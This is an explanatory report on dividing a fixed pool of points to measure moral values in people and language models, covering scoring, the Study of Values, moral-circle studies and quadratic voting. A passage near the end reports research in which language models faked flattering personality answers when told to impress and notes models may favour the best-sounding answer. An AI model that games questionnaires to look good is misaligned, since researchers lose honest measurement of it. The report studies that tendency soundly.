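# Dividing a Fixed Number of Points to Measure Moral Values in People and Language Models

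## The task, a worked example and where it comes from

Point allocation is a survey method for measuring how much different things matter to someone. The respondent gets a list of answers and a fixed number of points (the pool, often 10 or 100) and has to divide the whole pool among the answers, so giving more points to one answer leaves fewer for the others. Psychologists have used the method since the 1940s, at first to measure how strong a sensation seems. Market researchers later used it to study brands, and health economists used it to study the distribution of donor organs.

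The same task can measure moral values if the list consists of answers to a moral dilemma. A respondent reads about a situation in which two or more decent aims conflict, then divides the points among several possible actions. Researchers use many such allocations to try to estimate how much the respondent values, for example, fairness relative to loyalty. Language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also take the task because the dilemma and the reply are both text. There is little research on this exact combination, so most of the evidence comes from related studies in which people divided points among personality statements, patients or brands, or did something other than divide points.

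The definition needs very little notation. The economists Collewet and Koster (2023), in *Preference estimation from point allocation experiments*, give respondent $n$ a pool of $Q$ points for $J$ alternatives and write $q_{nj}$ for the number of points that go to alternative $j$. The only rule is that the respondent spends everything:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} q_{nj} = Q$$

Dividing each number by the pool gives the answer's share, $s_{nj} = q_{nj}/Q$. Shares run from 0 to 1 and add up to 1, so a researcher can put allocations of 10 points and of 100 points on one scale, though people may behave differently with the two pools.

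### Scoring the expense-claim dilemma

Suppose that a colleague who supports a sick parent has falsified an expense claim, and you find out. You could:

- A: report it
- B: say nothing
- C: ask them privately to repay it
- D: seek advice without naming them

One respondent divides 10 points by giving 6 to reporting, 3 to saying nothing, 1 to the private request and none to seeking advice. Someone could hold these preferences even though the second choice is the opposite of the first and the private request, the obvious compromise, gets only 1 point. They may think that a false claim ought to come out and that, if it isn't going to, the next best thing is to stay out of it.

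Dividing each answer's points by the total gives shares of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. These are shares of answers, but the researcher wants to measure values, so the researcher has to decide which value each answer stands for. Say that A stands for fairness (the same rules for everybody), B for loyalty (standing by the people around you), C for care (sparing someone hardship) and D for caution (finding out more before acting). The respondent's shares for the four values are then also 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.

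One dilemma is a poor basis for describing anybody, so the researcher adds more and averages the results. In a second dilemma, you teach an evening class, and an old friend who takes it has missed the pass mark by one point. If the friend fails, they will lose a job offer. You could record the fail (fairness), add the missing point (loyalty), record the fail and coach the friend for the resit for free (care), or ask another examiner for an opinion before doing anything (caution). The same respondent gives these options 2, 1, 5 and 2 points, in that order.

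The profile is the average share of each value over the dilemmas. With $M$ dilemmas, the profile score of value $v$ is

$$p_v = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{J} w_{mjv}\, s_{mj}$$

where $s_{mj}$ is the share of answer $j$ in dilemma $m$, and $w_{mjv}$ is 1 if that answer stands for value $v$ and 0 if it doesn't. An answer that expresses two values can have a weight of 0.5 for each, as long as its weights add up to 1.

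| Value | Share, expense claim | Share, exam mark | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Loyalty | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Care | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Caution | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The profile adds up to 1, like the shares it comes from. It is only a fair average if every dilemma has an answer for every value. If half the dilemmas offered no cautious answer, respondents could not give caution any points in them, and its score would be low because of the questionnaire rather than the respondent's values.

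The profile leaves out how concentrated each allocation was. The usual measure for that is entropy, which comes from information theory:

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{J} s_j \log_2 s_j$$

Answers with a share of zero add nothing to the sum. $H$ is 0 when one answer gets all the points, and it reaches its maximum, $\log_2 J$, when all the answers get the same number. With four answers the maximum is 2. For the expense claim the three non-zero terms are 0.44, 0.52 and 0.33, so $H$ is about 1.30. For the exam mark it is about 1.76. Raising 2 to the power $H$ gives the number of answers over which an even split would be equally spread out, which is about 2.5 for the expense claim and 3.4 for the exam mark.

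It matters where one computes the entropy. The profile above has an entropy of 1.85, higher than that of either dilemma. Now imagine someone who puts all 10 points on fairness in the first dilemma and all 10 on loyalty in the second. This person has no doubts in either case, and the entropy is 0 both times, yet the profile is half fairness and half loyalty and has an entropy of 1. A researcher who looks only at the profile can't tell this person from someone who splits 5-5 between fairness and loyalty every time. The sensible thing is to report the average entropy within dilemmas next to the entropy of the profile. (Collewet and Koster use entropy for another job, as part of a model of why respondents might like to spread their points around at all.)

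### How neighbouring formats treat the same dilemma

Several other formats look similar but work differently. The most familiar is the agreement rating, in which the respondent scores each answer separately, for instance from 1 to 7. Our respondent could give 6 to reporting, 6 to the private request and 5 to each of the other two. According to the guide to *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)*, some people rate nearly everything highly while others give few high ratings, and researchers have to correct for this difference when they compare people.

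In her encyclopedia article *Personality Assessment, Forced-Choice*, the psychologist Anna Brown classes point allocation as a kind of forced choice, along with rankings and Q-sorts, because they all require respondents to compare the options with one another. In the narrow sense, which separates these formats, a forced choice means picking one answer, with no way to abstain or divide points. In that format, our respondent would pick A, and the researcher wouldn't learn that saying nothing came second, with half as many points.

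A ranking gives only the order of the options, here A, B, C, D. Allocations of 4-3-2-1 and 6-3-1-0 both produce that ranking, and so does 9-1-0-0 if the respondent has to break the tie at the bottom and puts C above D. But someone who allocates 4-3-2-1 is close to indifferent, while someone who allocates 9-1-0-0 has hardly any doubt.

In a Q-sort, the respondent places statements in piles whose sizes the researcher set in advance. Brown's example has ten statements and five piles, which hold 1, 2, 4, 2 and 1 statements and run from very untrue to very true. Even a respondent who finds nothing very true has to put one statement in the "very true" pile. Four answers are too few for this format, but a researcher could set piles of 1, 2 and 1. A would go on top, D at the bottom, and B and C would share the middle even though one got three times as many points as the other.

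Quadratic voting also gives each respondent a budget, but they spend it on votes for or against each of several issues, and $n$ votes on one issue cost $n^2$ credits. It normally deals with separate proposals, not rival answers to one question. Adapted to the dilemma, 10 credits could buy three votes for reporting (9 credits) and one vote against saying nothing (1 credit). Each additional vote on an issue costs more than the last, whereas in point allocation the tenth point on an answer costs the same as the first. Quadratic voting also lets respondents vote against an option instead of just giving it no points.

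The number of possible responses gives a rough idea of how fine-grained each format is. With four answers, there are 4 forced choices, 12 ways to fill piles of 1, 2 and 1, 24 rankings without ties, and 286 ways to divide 10 whole points. These counts are upper limits on what a researcher could learn, because people may not be able to distinguish a preference worth 6 points from one worth 7. Even if they can, researchers disagree about what the numbers mean. Brown takes 40 points against 10 to mean a preference four times as strong, which is one of several readings.

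### Constant-sum scaling and the Study of Values

Point allocation has two origins. One is constant-sum scaling, a technique for measuring sensations and other subjective qualities. Collewet and Koster trace it to papers by Metfessel (1947) and Comrey (1950) and a textbook by Guilford (1954). The name was in use by 1956, when Dudek and Baker published *The Constant-Sum Method Applied to Scaling Subjective Dimensions*. A judge compared two stimuli and divided a fixed total between them according to their intensity. Comrey argued for presenting two at a time because it made the judge's work easier. Guilford, and much later Moore and Lehmann, compared pairs with larger sets and found no systematic difference in the answers, which gives some support for offering four items at once.

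The main alternative to constant-sum scaling came from Louis Thurstone, who showed in 1927 how to work out the distance between two stimuli from how often judges pick one over the other. The more evenly the judgments split, the closer the two stimuli must be. The encyclopedia article *Scaling* contrasts methods of this kind with those that take the distances directly from the numbers judges give. Constant-sum scaling, one of the direct methods, needs far fewer judgments but relies heavily on the judge's numbers. An experimenter can compare those numbers with a physical measurement for loudness or weight, but no such measurement exists for the wrongness of a false expense claim.

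The method spread from psychology to marketing and health research. Collewet and Koster list a 1978 marketing study in which respondents compared brands, and later health studies in which people divided donor livers among patients or a budget among health programmes. Test designers also use the method. In *A Lognormal Ipsative Model for Multidimensional Compositional Items*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) built an online test of values in which 512 people aged 13 to 51 divided points among statements. They also describe a well-known questionnaire on organizational culture in which respondents divide 100 points among four statements, six times. The values test is fairly close to the subject of this report, but its respondents divided points among general statements and had no dilemma to resolve.

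The task also descends from the Study of Values, a test that the psychologists Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon published in 1931. *Changes in Patterns of Personal Values in Relation to Open-Closed Belief Systems* (Kemp, 1957) reprints the test and its manual. Allport and Vernon wanted to measure six kinds of value that the German scholar Eduard Spranger had described: theoretical (the search for truth), economic (usefulness), aesthetic (form and harmony), social (love of people), political (power) and religious (unity with the whole of things).

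Part I of the test has 30 questions with two answers each, and respondents split 3 points between the answers. One question asks whether they would rather teach poetry, which counts as aesthetic, or chemistry and physics, which counts as theoretical. Only four splits are allowed. Respondents write 3-0 if they agree with the first answer and disagree with the second, 2-1 if they slightly prefer the first, and 0-3 or 1-2 for the reverse. Since 3 is an odd number, they can't rate the two answers equally. Part II has 15 questions with four answers each, which respondents rank from 1 to 4, so only Part I uses point allocation. Its four splits carry no more detail than a choice between "much more", "slightly more", "slightly less" and "much less".

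Because each question has a fixed total, the whole test does too. Each value has 20 of the 120 answers, 10 in each part. Part I has 30 questions worth 3 points each, for a total of 90. In Part II, 1 is the rank for the best answer, so the scorer subtracts each value's total from 40 to make higher scores mean stronger values. The ranks over the 15 questions add up to 150, and subtracting that from 240 (six times 40) leaves another 90. Everyone therefore gets 180 points across the six values, an average of 30 per value. Such scores are ipsative, meaning that they compare a person's values only with one another. Allport and Vernon point out in the manual that an apathetic person's highest value may be weaker than the lowest value of someone more driven.

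The figure of 40 is a slight simplification. In trials, people found the theoretical and social answers a little more attractive than the rest. Allport and Vernon adjusted for this, so the scorer subtracts the theoretical total from 39 and the economic total from 41. Anyone who writes dilemmas will meet the same problem. If nearly everybody likes the quiet word with the colleague, nearly everybody will score high on care, perhaps because answer C is so reasonable.

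Gardner Lindzey joined Allport and Vernon for later editions, so psychologists usually call the test the Allport-Vernon-Lindzey Study of Values. Sidanius (1974), who reviewed four decades of research on the test, dates the revisions to 1951 and 1960 and prints sample questions from a later version. In that version, respondents give 4 to their first choice in Part II, so a higher number shows a stronger preference in both parts.

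### Linking answers to values

Scoring the Study of Values, like scoring the expense claim, depends on a key that assigns each answer to a value. The key is the researcher's own judgment. Respondents never see it and may have meant something quite different by their answers.

Doig (1951) tested this directly. For a master's thesis at the University of Ottawa, Doig had 30 people with graduate or professional training take the Study of Values and then interviewed them about the reasons for their answers. Doig wrote down the motive each answer was supposed to reflect, compared it with the reason the person gave, and called the answer valid, invalid or indeterminate.

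People's reasons matched the value being scored for some answers but not others. All 8 people who favoured an evening of ballet gave reasons that fitted the aesthetic value. Thirteen people liked the idea of a holiday in a secluded place with fine scenery, which also counts as aesthetic, but 8 of them mainly wanted to get out of the city and rest. Sixteen people preferred teaching law to teaching economics, which the key counts as political, but Doig found none whose reason had to do with power or control. Six had clearly different reasons, such as an interest in people or in abstract ideas, and the other ten gave reasons too vague to classify.

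Doig alone chose the criteria, ran the interviews and judged the replies, so the exact counts don't deserve much weight. But Doig judged generously, accepting any reason that touched on the value at all. It seems that mismatches are common for some answers and rare for others, and that a researcher can't easily guess which from the wording.

Allport and Vernon also had supporting evidence. Male law students averaged 37.1 on the political value, well above the general average of 30. (The question about teaching law can explain only a little of this, since it adds at most 1.5 points to what an even split would give.) Both findings can be true, because individual misreadings partly cancel out when a researcher averages over a group. A key may therefore describe law students in general well enough and still misdescribe a particular law student. Doig cites a study of a different questionnaire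 in which Philip Eisenberg asked students what each question had meant to them. The questions separated high scorers from low scorers very well, yet no question meant the same thing to everyone, and some people said yes for the same reason that others said no.

With moral dilemmas the danger is at least as great, because people can do the same thing for many reasons. In the expense claim dilemma, the key counted the 3 points for saying nothing as loyalty to a colleague. But the respondent may have been thinking of the sick parent, in which case the points belong under care. If we move them, the shares for the expense claim become 0.6 for fairness and 0.4 for care, and the two-dilemma profile changes to 0.4 for fairness, 0.05 for loyalty, 0.45 for care and 0.1 for caution. Care then replaces fairness as the respondent's top value, even though the respondent divided the points in the same way.

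Researchers can check a key before relying on it. The most direct way is Doig's, which is to ask a sample of respondents for their reasons and see how often these match the key. An easier way is to ask several people who don't know the key which value each answer expresses, then rewrite the answers on which they disagree. "Say nothing, because they have enough to deal with at home" is much harder to mistake for loyalty than "say nothing", though it also draws the respondent's attention to that reason. If an answer is still ambiguous, the researcher can compute the profile under each plausible key and report a first value only if it comes first under all of them, which is not the case for our respondent.

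## What an allocation shows that an agreement rating does not

In the expense-claim dilemma, the respondent gave every answer an agreement rating of 5 or 6 out of 7 but divided the 10 points 6-3-1-0. The private request got the same rating as reporting but only a sixth as many points. The two results can be consistent, since someone can find a private request acceptable and still think that reporting is clearly right. A researcher who had only the ratings wouldn't know that the respondent preferred reporting to the private request.

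People can sincerely endorse many values at once, and a rating scale lets them score every one highly because a high score for one takes nothing away from the others. The argument for point allocation is that ratings therefore leave out what people put first when they can't have everything, while a limited pool of points makes them show it. Most of this sounds plausible, but the last step is weak because the pool may create a conflict between someone's values rather than reveal an existing one.

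### One hundred moral units, sixteen circles

The studies that come closest to testing this argument are about the moral circle, meaning the people and other beings whose treatment someone regards as a matter of right and wrong. In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019) examined whether American liberals and conservatives draw this circle differently. In their Study 3a, 131 US residents from an online job marketplace divided 100 "moral units" among 16 categories. These ranged from immediate family, friends, acquaintances and fellow citizens to the rest of humanity, mammals, other animals, alien life, plants, rocks and finally "all things in existence". The participants therefore divided concern among groups of beings, not support among answers to a dilemma.

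The instructions compared the units to a currency and explained that the categories didn't overlap, so units given to the extended family wouldn't also cover the immediate family. Participants did the task twice in random order, once for how they divide their concern in daily life and once for how one ideally should divide it.

More conservative people gave more units to the nine human categories. The correlation was 0.32 for daily life, which means that ideology accounts for about 10% of the variation between people, and 0.26 for the ideal. The correlations for nonhumans are equal in size but negative, because every unit that doesn't go to humans goes to something else. The researchers also multiplied the units in each category by its position on the list, from 1 to 16, and added up the results. More conservative people had lower totals, with correlations of −0.33 for daily life and −0.24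 for the ideal. These patterns remained when the researchers allowed for age, gender and education.

Liberals came closer to treating humans and nonhumans equally, but the scores are averages over nine human and seven nonhuman categories, so equal scores mean about 56 units for humans and 44 for nonhumans. Someone who spread the units evenly over the list without much thought would get the same result. The sample was also small, with 64 liberals, 31 moderates and 36 conservatives. The blog post *moral circles* (2024) reanalyzes the data and calls the trend fairly weak, noting that only 11 participants described themselves as very liberal.

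### Why the heatmap doesn't show the units

The study is best known for two heatmaps that became a political meme. The bright area lies further from the centre on the liberals' heatmap than on the conservatives'. Dolan (2026) reports in *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* that right-wing commentators and the US Department of Homeland Security used the picture to claim that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their own family and friends.

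The heatmaps show responses to a separate task, not the moral units. Participants saw the 16 categories as concentric circles and clicked on the one that marked the extent of their moral circle. The instructions, reprinted in *moral circles*, said that each number included all the numbers below it, so a click on 10, all mammals, also included family, friends and all other people. A click shows how far someone's concern extends, but not how they distribute it among the categories within that limit.

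A person could give 40 units to immediate family and 4 to each of the other 15 categories, for a total of 100. Because this person cares at least a little about everything on the list, they would click on the outermost circle. On the heatmap, they would look like someone whose concern lies with rocks and distant galaxies, even though they gave their family ten times as many units as any other category.

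The original caption makes the mistake easy because it describes the heatmaps as showing the "highest moral allocation" and measures the colour scale in units. The scale's maximum is 20 for liberals and 12 for conservatives, so the same colour stands for different values in the two heatmaps. Liberals' concern does seem to extend further, since they still clicked further out when the blogger rebuilt the maps from the click coordinates. But someone can extend their concern a long way without ranking strangers above their children.

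### Lifting the limit

Waytz and colleagues recognized that the 100-unit limit was artificial. They cited earlier research suggesting that people distribute empathy as if it were limited, and ran Study 3b to check. In that study, 263 US residents (176 liberals, 45 moderates and 42 conservatives) could give as many units as they liked to any category. The totals ranged from 10 to $10^{53}$.

Conservatives in Study 3b again gave a larger proportion of their units to humans, so the direction of the difference doesn't depend on giving people a fixed pool. The correlation was only 0.14, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation. The limit may have exaggerated the difference, but we can't conclude that from these studies because the samples differed, and Study 3b had a much larger share of liberals.

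Although participants could allocate as many units as they liked, the researchers divided each person's units by that person's total. The human and nonhuman proportions therefore add up to 1, as they would with a fixed pool, so they don't show that concern for animals doesn't reduce concern for people. The researchers also compared the raw totals, found no relation with ideology, and concluded that liberals and conservatives differ in how they distribute their moral regard and not in how much they have. It would be hard to rely much on that result, however.

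 With totals that range this widely, a correlation depends almost entirely on the few people who typed the largest numbers.

### Free ratings and 100 points from the same people

Law, Bae and colleagues (2026) tested the meme's claim directly in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion*. Liane Young co-wrote both this paper and the 2019 one. The researchers began with free ratings on the Moral Expansiveness Scale, on which people score each being or group from 0 (outside their moral boundary) to 3 (in their innermost circle). One sample of 1,000 people was representative of US adults, and four online samples added another 3,201 people.

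Nearly every political group rated close relations highest. The very conservative respondents in the national sample were the exception. They showed no clear gap between relatives and outsiders because they rated their relatives a little lower. Law told Dolan that this result didn't recur in the later study and is best treated as a lead for future work.

The ratings also bear on whether people can endorse many values at once. *Dispelling the Myth of Moral Inversion*, an earlier preprint on the same samples, reports that people with more concern for distant others tended to have more concern for close others too. We would expect this if caring about strangers takes nothing from one's family. But a habit of rating nearly everything highly would also produce a positive correlation, even among people who feel torn. Free ratings can therefore hide a trade-off, though making people divide a fixed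 pool of points can also create one.

Study 2 is the most useful part for comparing the two formats because the same 899 adults did both tasks. The researchers preregistered their plan and recruited roughly equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Participants gave free ratings to close others, human outgroups, future generations, animals, plants, technological agents and criminals, then divided 100 points among categories like these.

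Greater concern for distant beings went with less concern for close ones in the allocation, but not in the free ratings. Liberals gave more points than conservatives to plants and future generations, and slightly fewer to family and friends. Every political group still gave the most points to close others. The ideological differences were small compared with this shared ordering, and Law reports that they often explained 1 to 3% of the variance.

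An extra point for plants has to come from somewhere, so the trade-off itself is not a finding. But participants chose where the point came from, and free ratings can't show that choice. Liberals could have taken all their extra points from criminals and machines, but on average they took a few from family and friends as well.

Law also argues that earlier tasks were a poor way to look for trade-offs because they assumed that concern expands outward step by step. This is right about the clicks but less convincing for the moral units in Study 3a, because participants could give any number of units to any category, including more to strangers than to family.

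### When the pool creates the conflict

The objection about scarcity succeeds or fails depending on what people are dividing. Money and time are limited, so an evening spent with a sick neighbour can't be spent with one's children, and a fixed pool is a fair model of that. Respect isn't limited in the same way, since deciding that it is wrong to torture animals doesn't make someone more willing to torture people. But if that person has to divide 100 points of "moral concern", they will give humans fewer points than they would have otherwise, and the researcher may record a sacrifice that the person never made.

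Point allocation is easier to justify for moral dilemmas, because the options already conflict. You can't both report the expense claim and say nothing about it, so a respondent who gives 6 points to reporting it and 3 to saying nothing is dividing support between mutually exclusive actions.

The same objection applies when the researcher turns shares of answers into a profile of values. In the two-dilemma profile, fairness got 0.4 and loyalty 0.2. These scores describe what the respondent favoured when fairness and loyalty conflicted. They don't show that the respondent thinks loyalty matters only half as much, or feels any conflict between the two in ordinary life, where being fair to colleagues is usually also a way of being loyal to them.

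A change of format can also shrink a difference between groups. Liberals and conservatives differ when they rate abstract moral principles such as care, loyalty and authority. But when Blumenau and Lauderdale asked people in the UK and the US to compare moral violations, in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, the two sides relied on very similar principles. These respondents were comparing instead of rating, and they were judging violations instead of general principles, so either change might explain the result.

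The practical answer is to collect both measures, as Law and colleagues did, since shares alone can't show which of two people cares more.

### Which answers predict what people do

So far the evidence shows that a fixed pool changes people's answers. Political scientists have tested whether it also improves them by comparing the answers with what people do. Their experiments mostly use quadratic voting, in which the number of points needed rises with the square of the number of votes cast on an issue.

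Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, explain why ratings might fall short. Survey respondents lose nothing by exaggerating, so a committed party supporter can "strongly favour" the party's position on every issue without caring much about most of them. The top category then mixes people who would act on their opinion with people who are only being loyal to the party. A budget discourages exaggeration because credits spent on one issue aren't available for another that the respondent cares about. It may also help people work out priorities they hadn't thought about.

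In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) found some signs of this. They randomly assigned about 3,200 registered US voters to judge the same ten policy proposals by rating them, by quadratic voting, or by both. The quadratic voters, who had 100 credits to spend, gave fewer extreme answers than people who rated the proposals. They also took longer, about 132 seconds compared with 102, and revised their answers about five times compared with once.

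These differences are weaker evidence of careful thought than they look. Nobody with 100 credits can cast more than three votes on each of the ten proposals (three each takes 90 credits, and four each would take 160), so the budget rules out many extreme answers whatever people think. The software also counted a revision whenever someone added another vote to the same proposal after a pause of two seconds, and most of the revisions made a vote stronger. Some of these revisions may have come from respondents spending leftover credits rather than weighing abortion against the minimum wage.

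Cavaillé and colleagues had a better test. In October 2018, they randomly assigned 3,551 US adults to one of three formats, covering ten policy issues:

- ratings, from strong opposition to strong support
- the same ratings followed by a question on how important the issue was to the respondent personally
- quadratic voting with 100 credits

They then gave people chances to act. Respondents decided how much of a possible $100 prize they would donate to a group for or against gun control or immigration. Funding rules later prevented the donations, so the winners kept everything, but nobody knew this when deciding. Four months later, 1,569 respondents returned for two more tasks. They could write to senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage, and the researchers measured how much they wrote. They also decided how much of another possible prize to give to a political independent.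 They then learned that this person had backed one group in favour of immigration and one against gun control, and could change the gift.

For each format, the researchers measured the gap in behaviour between people at the two ends of the scale. The table shows how much wider that gap was than with ratings alone, in standard deviations of the behaviour, with standard errors in brackets.

| Behaviour | Quadratic voting | Ratings plus importance |
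|---|---|---|
| Donation on gun control | 0.59 (0.14) | 0.20 (0.10) |
| Donation on immigration | 0.37 (0.13) | 0.19 (0.10) |
| Letter on the minimum wage | 0.03 (0.24) | 0.08 (0.19) |
| Letter on abortion | 0.68 (0.21) | 0.38 (0.17) |
| Cut in the gift, in dollars | 0.46 (0.34) | 0.39 (0.33) |
| Cut in the gift, as a proportion | 0.98 (0.37) | 0.38 (0.33) |

Quadratic voting did best overall. For gun control, the gap between the donations of the strongest opponents and the strongest supporters was about $20 wider with quadratic voting than with ratings. For the minimum wage, quadratic voting had almost no advantage. It also did clearly better than ratings plus importance on the donations, but on the later tasks, which had fewer respondents, the researchers couldn't rule out that the two were equally good.

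Plain ratings also did reasonably well. People at the ends of the rating scale behaved differently from everyone else on all six measures, so ratings do carry some information about priorities. They are less informative mainly when nearly everybody gives the same answer. For example, most people strongly supported equal pay for women and men, so their ratings revealed little about who they were. With quadratic voting, women were more willing to spend credits on equal pay, and the proportion of women rose steadily with the number of votes for it.

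A wider gap between the extremes doesn't necessarily improve predictions for the average person. Casting seven votes on one issue used 49 of the 100 credits, so the few people who did it must have cared unusually strongly, whereas anyone could choose the top rating. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that the noise in the answers grew along with the signal. More respondents also dropped out under quadratic voting, 6% compared with 1% in the other groups.

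Better measurement may not lead to better decisions either. *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?* (Bassetti, Chen and Dias) describes a small pilot in Brisbane in which city councillors received summaries of residents' views based on either ratings or quadratic voting. The councillors' votes followed residents' views about equally closely in both cases.

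### Priced votes and plain points

These experiments support the idea that a shared budget can separate strong preferences from weak ones. They don't show that a plain division of points does the same, because in quadratic voting each extra vote on an issue also uses more of the budget than the last.

The price matters in theory. Suppose that someone cares about issue $j$ with strength $u_j$, regards each vote $v_j$ as worth that much, and has $B$ credits. They want to make $\sum_j u_j v_j$ as large as possible while keeping $\sum_j v_j^2$ within $B$. If fractions of votes are allowed, the best purchase is

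$$v_j = u_j\sqrt{\frac{B}{\sum_k u_k^2}}$$

so the votes are proportional to how much the person cares. Someone who cares three times as much about reporting as about loyalty, and who has 10 credits, should buy three votes for the first and one for the second. The third vote for reporting already costs 5 credits, while the first vote for loyalty costs only 1.

With plain points, someone who reasons this way should put all 10 on reporting, since every point moved to loyalty replaces something worth 3 with something worth 1. Few people treat a survey like this, and most probably spread their points because they take the question as a request to do so. Plain points are proportional to how much people care only if respondents choose to make them so.

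A little direct evidence also comes from two online experiments in *I Can Show What I Really Like* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2021). They compared quadratic voting with ratings by checking both against how people would donate a possible $35 prize. Quadratic voting matched the donations better, particularly when people had a medium or large budget of vote credits. The researchers' group, the Crowd Dynamics Lab, then ran a third experiment to see which part of quadratic voting was responsible. Giving people a budget but making every vote use the same number of credits did not do significantly better than ratings. Neither did making each additional vote use more credits without setting a budget.

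The lab describes these results as preliminary, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two formats are equally good. But they are the closest thing to a test of plain points against behaviour, and they aren't encouraging. Cavaillé and colleagues didn't test a format in which every vote uses the same number of points, though they recommend it for future work. The moral-circle studies by Waytz and colleagues and Law and colleagues compared people's points with their politics and their other answers, but not with their behaviour.

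### Models that can claim every virtue

A language model, like a person, can rate itself as kind, hard-working, calm and curious all at once, and its training may well push it towards such answers. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested whether asking models to compare statements makes flattering answers harder to give. The statements described personality, not moral values, and the models compared them in pairs without dividing any points.

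The researchers wrote descriptions of 50 imaginary people, each with known levels of five personality traits: agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness. Nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families answered a questionnaire as each of these people, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to make the best possible impression.

The models responded to the same 60 statements in two formats. In one, they rated from 1 to 7 how accurately each statement described them. In the other, they compared the statements in 30 pairs, choosing one of seven answers from "left much more accurate" through "about the same" to "right much more accurate". This format, called graded forced choice, is closely related to point allocation, because 6 whole points can be divided between two statements in seven ways.

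The study stands out for pairing statements that are almost equally desirable. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the social desirability of each statement from 1 to 9, and the researchers checked that these models' ratings of trait words agreed closely with people's (a correlation of 0.95). An optimisation program then used the ratings to pair statements about different traits. It matched "Respect others" with "Remain calm under pressure", for example, and "Cut others to pieces" with "Dislike myself". The ratings within a pair differed by 0.03 points on average and 0.18 at most, so choosing one statement over the other did little to make a model look better.

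To measure faking, the researchers estimated each imaginary person's traits under both instructions and divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. With ratings, all nine models shifted in the flattering direction on all five traits, and most models' overall shifts were above 0.5, which the researchers consider unacceptably large. With matched pairs, the shift fell sharply for every model, usually below 0.5 and often near zero, though a few models still showed noticeable faking.

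Under honest instructions, however, the ratings often reproduced the personalities in the descriptions more accurately than the pairs did. With the pairs, the correlation between the intended and estimated traits stayed at 0.5 or above for most models, which the researchers regard as acceptable. The pairs may have been less accurate partly because 60 statements yield 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

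The average shift could also be small because the models answered "about the same" to every pair when told to impress. High scores would then fall and low scores would rise, leaving the average little changed. The accuracy figures don't rule this out, because they come from the honest condition. It would help to know whether the models still answered as 50 different people when told to impress.

*Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that forced choices distinguished six models from one another better than ratings did, and that the results depended less on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. For people, however, the psychologist Bo Zhang told the University of Illinois that ordinary forced choices often give less reliable scores than ratings and are harder to answer, so his team turned to the graded version.

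Okada and colleagues didn't include pairs that differed in desirability, so their experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from comparing and how much came from matching the pairs on desirability. This matters to anyone who writes dilemmas, because a fixed pool stops a model from giving every answer the top score but doesn't stop it from putting all its points on the answer that sounds best. In the expense-claim dilemma, that answer is probably the private request, which sounds kind and responsible, while "say nothing" sounds like a cover-up.

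## What a point stands for

The rules of point allocation don't define what a point means, so respondents can use the numbers in different ways. Someone who divides 10 points 6-3-1-0 over the expense claim could mean at least six things by it.

| Reading | What 6-3-1-0 means | What we would then expect |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Reporting is best, then saying nothing, then the private request, then advice | 5-3-2-0 would have done just as well |
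| Strength of preference | Reporting is twice as good as saying nothing, or better by three units | Direct questions about the gaps get matching answers |
| Chance of choosing | There is a 60% chance that the person would report | They report in about six of ten such cases |
| Confidence | The person is 60% sure that reporting is right | A convincing argument moves the points |
| Weight of reasons | Reporting has 60% of the weight behind it | The points stay put even if the person has no doubts |
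| Compromise | The person wants a mixture that is mostly reporting | They prefer the mixture to any single answer |

The order reading assumes the least and is hard to rule out. A person who has only a ranking in mind still has to write numbers, and the obvious way is to take the equally spaced numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 and scale them up to a total of 10. Rounded to whole points, that gives 5-3-2-0, and moving one point turns it into 6-3-1-0. A single allocation like our respondent's is therefore very weak evidence of anything beyond a ranking.

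A person's confidence that an option is right can differ from the chance that they will choose it. If you are 60% sure that reporting is right, and you only want to do the right thing, you should report every time, because keeping quiet in four cases out of ten would make you wrong more often. For the same reason, a language model that picks reporting in every repeat of a forced choice doesn't necessarily contradict its own 6-3-1-0 split. The chance can also be lower than the confidence. Someone may be 90% sure that they ought to report a colleague but, knowing that they hate confrontation, think there is only a 50% chance that they will.

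The same split of points can reflect how strong a respondent thinks the reasons are on each side or how confident they are about which side wins. Suppose the only options are to report the claim or say nothing. One respondent is certain that the duty to be honest and the duty to stand by a colleague weigh exactly the same here. Another is sure that one of these duties overrides the other but can't tell which. Both answer 5-5, so their answers have the same entropy. Good advice might move the unsure respondent to 9-1 or 1-9, but the certain respondent has no reason to seek it.

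The compromise reading makes most sense when the thing being allocated can be divided. A respondent who splits ten donor livers 6-4 between two groups of patients describes an outcome that a hospital could carry out. A single decision about whether to report a colleague can't be split, so a 6-4 answer would have to mean a policy over many cases, such as reporting six false claims in ten, which few people would defend as fair.

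### Differences, ratios and probabilities

Collewet and Koster review what researchers in several fields have assumed about points, and derive the equation that each assumption lets a researcher estimate. The paper adds some new theory but has no data of its own. They write $V_j$ for the value a respondent sees in alternative $j$, which depends on the alternative's attributes $X_j$. For the expense claim, the attributes might be how much hardship an answer causes and whether the truth comes out. The researcher wants to estimate $\beta$, the weight of each attribute.

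On the most cautious view, more points for one answer show only that the respondent prefers it. A slightly bolder view treats every point as a small vote that the respondent casts separately, with the same probabilities each time. For two answers, the best estimate of the probability of preferring $j$ to $k$ is then

$$P(j \succ k) = \frac{q_j}{q_j+q_k}$$

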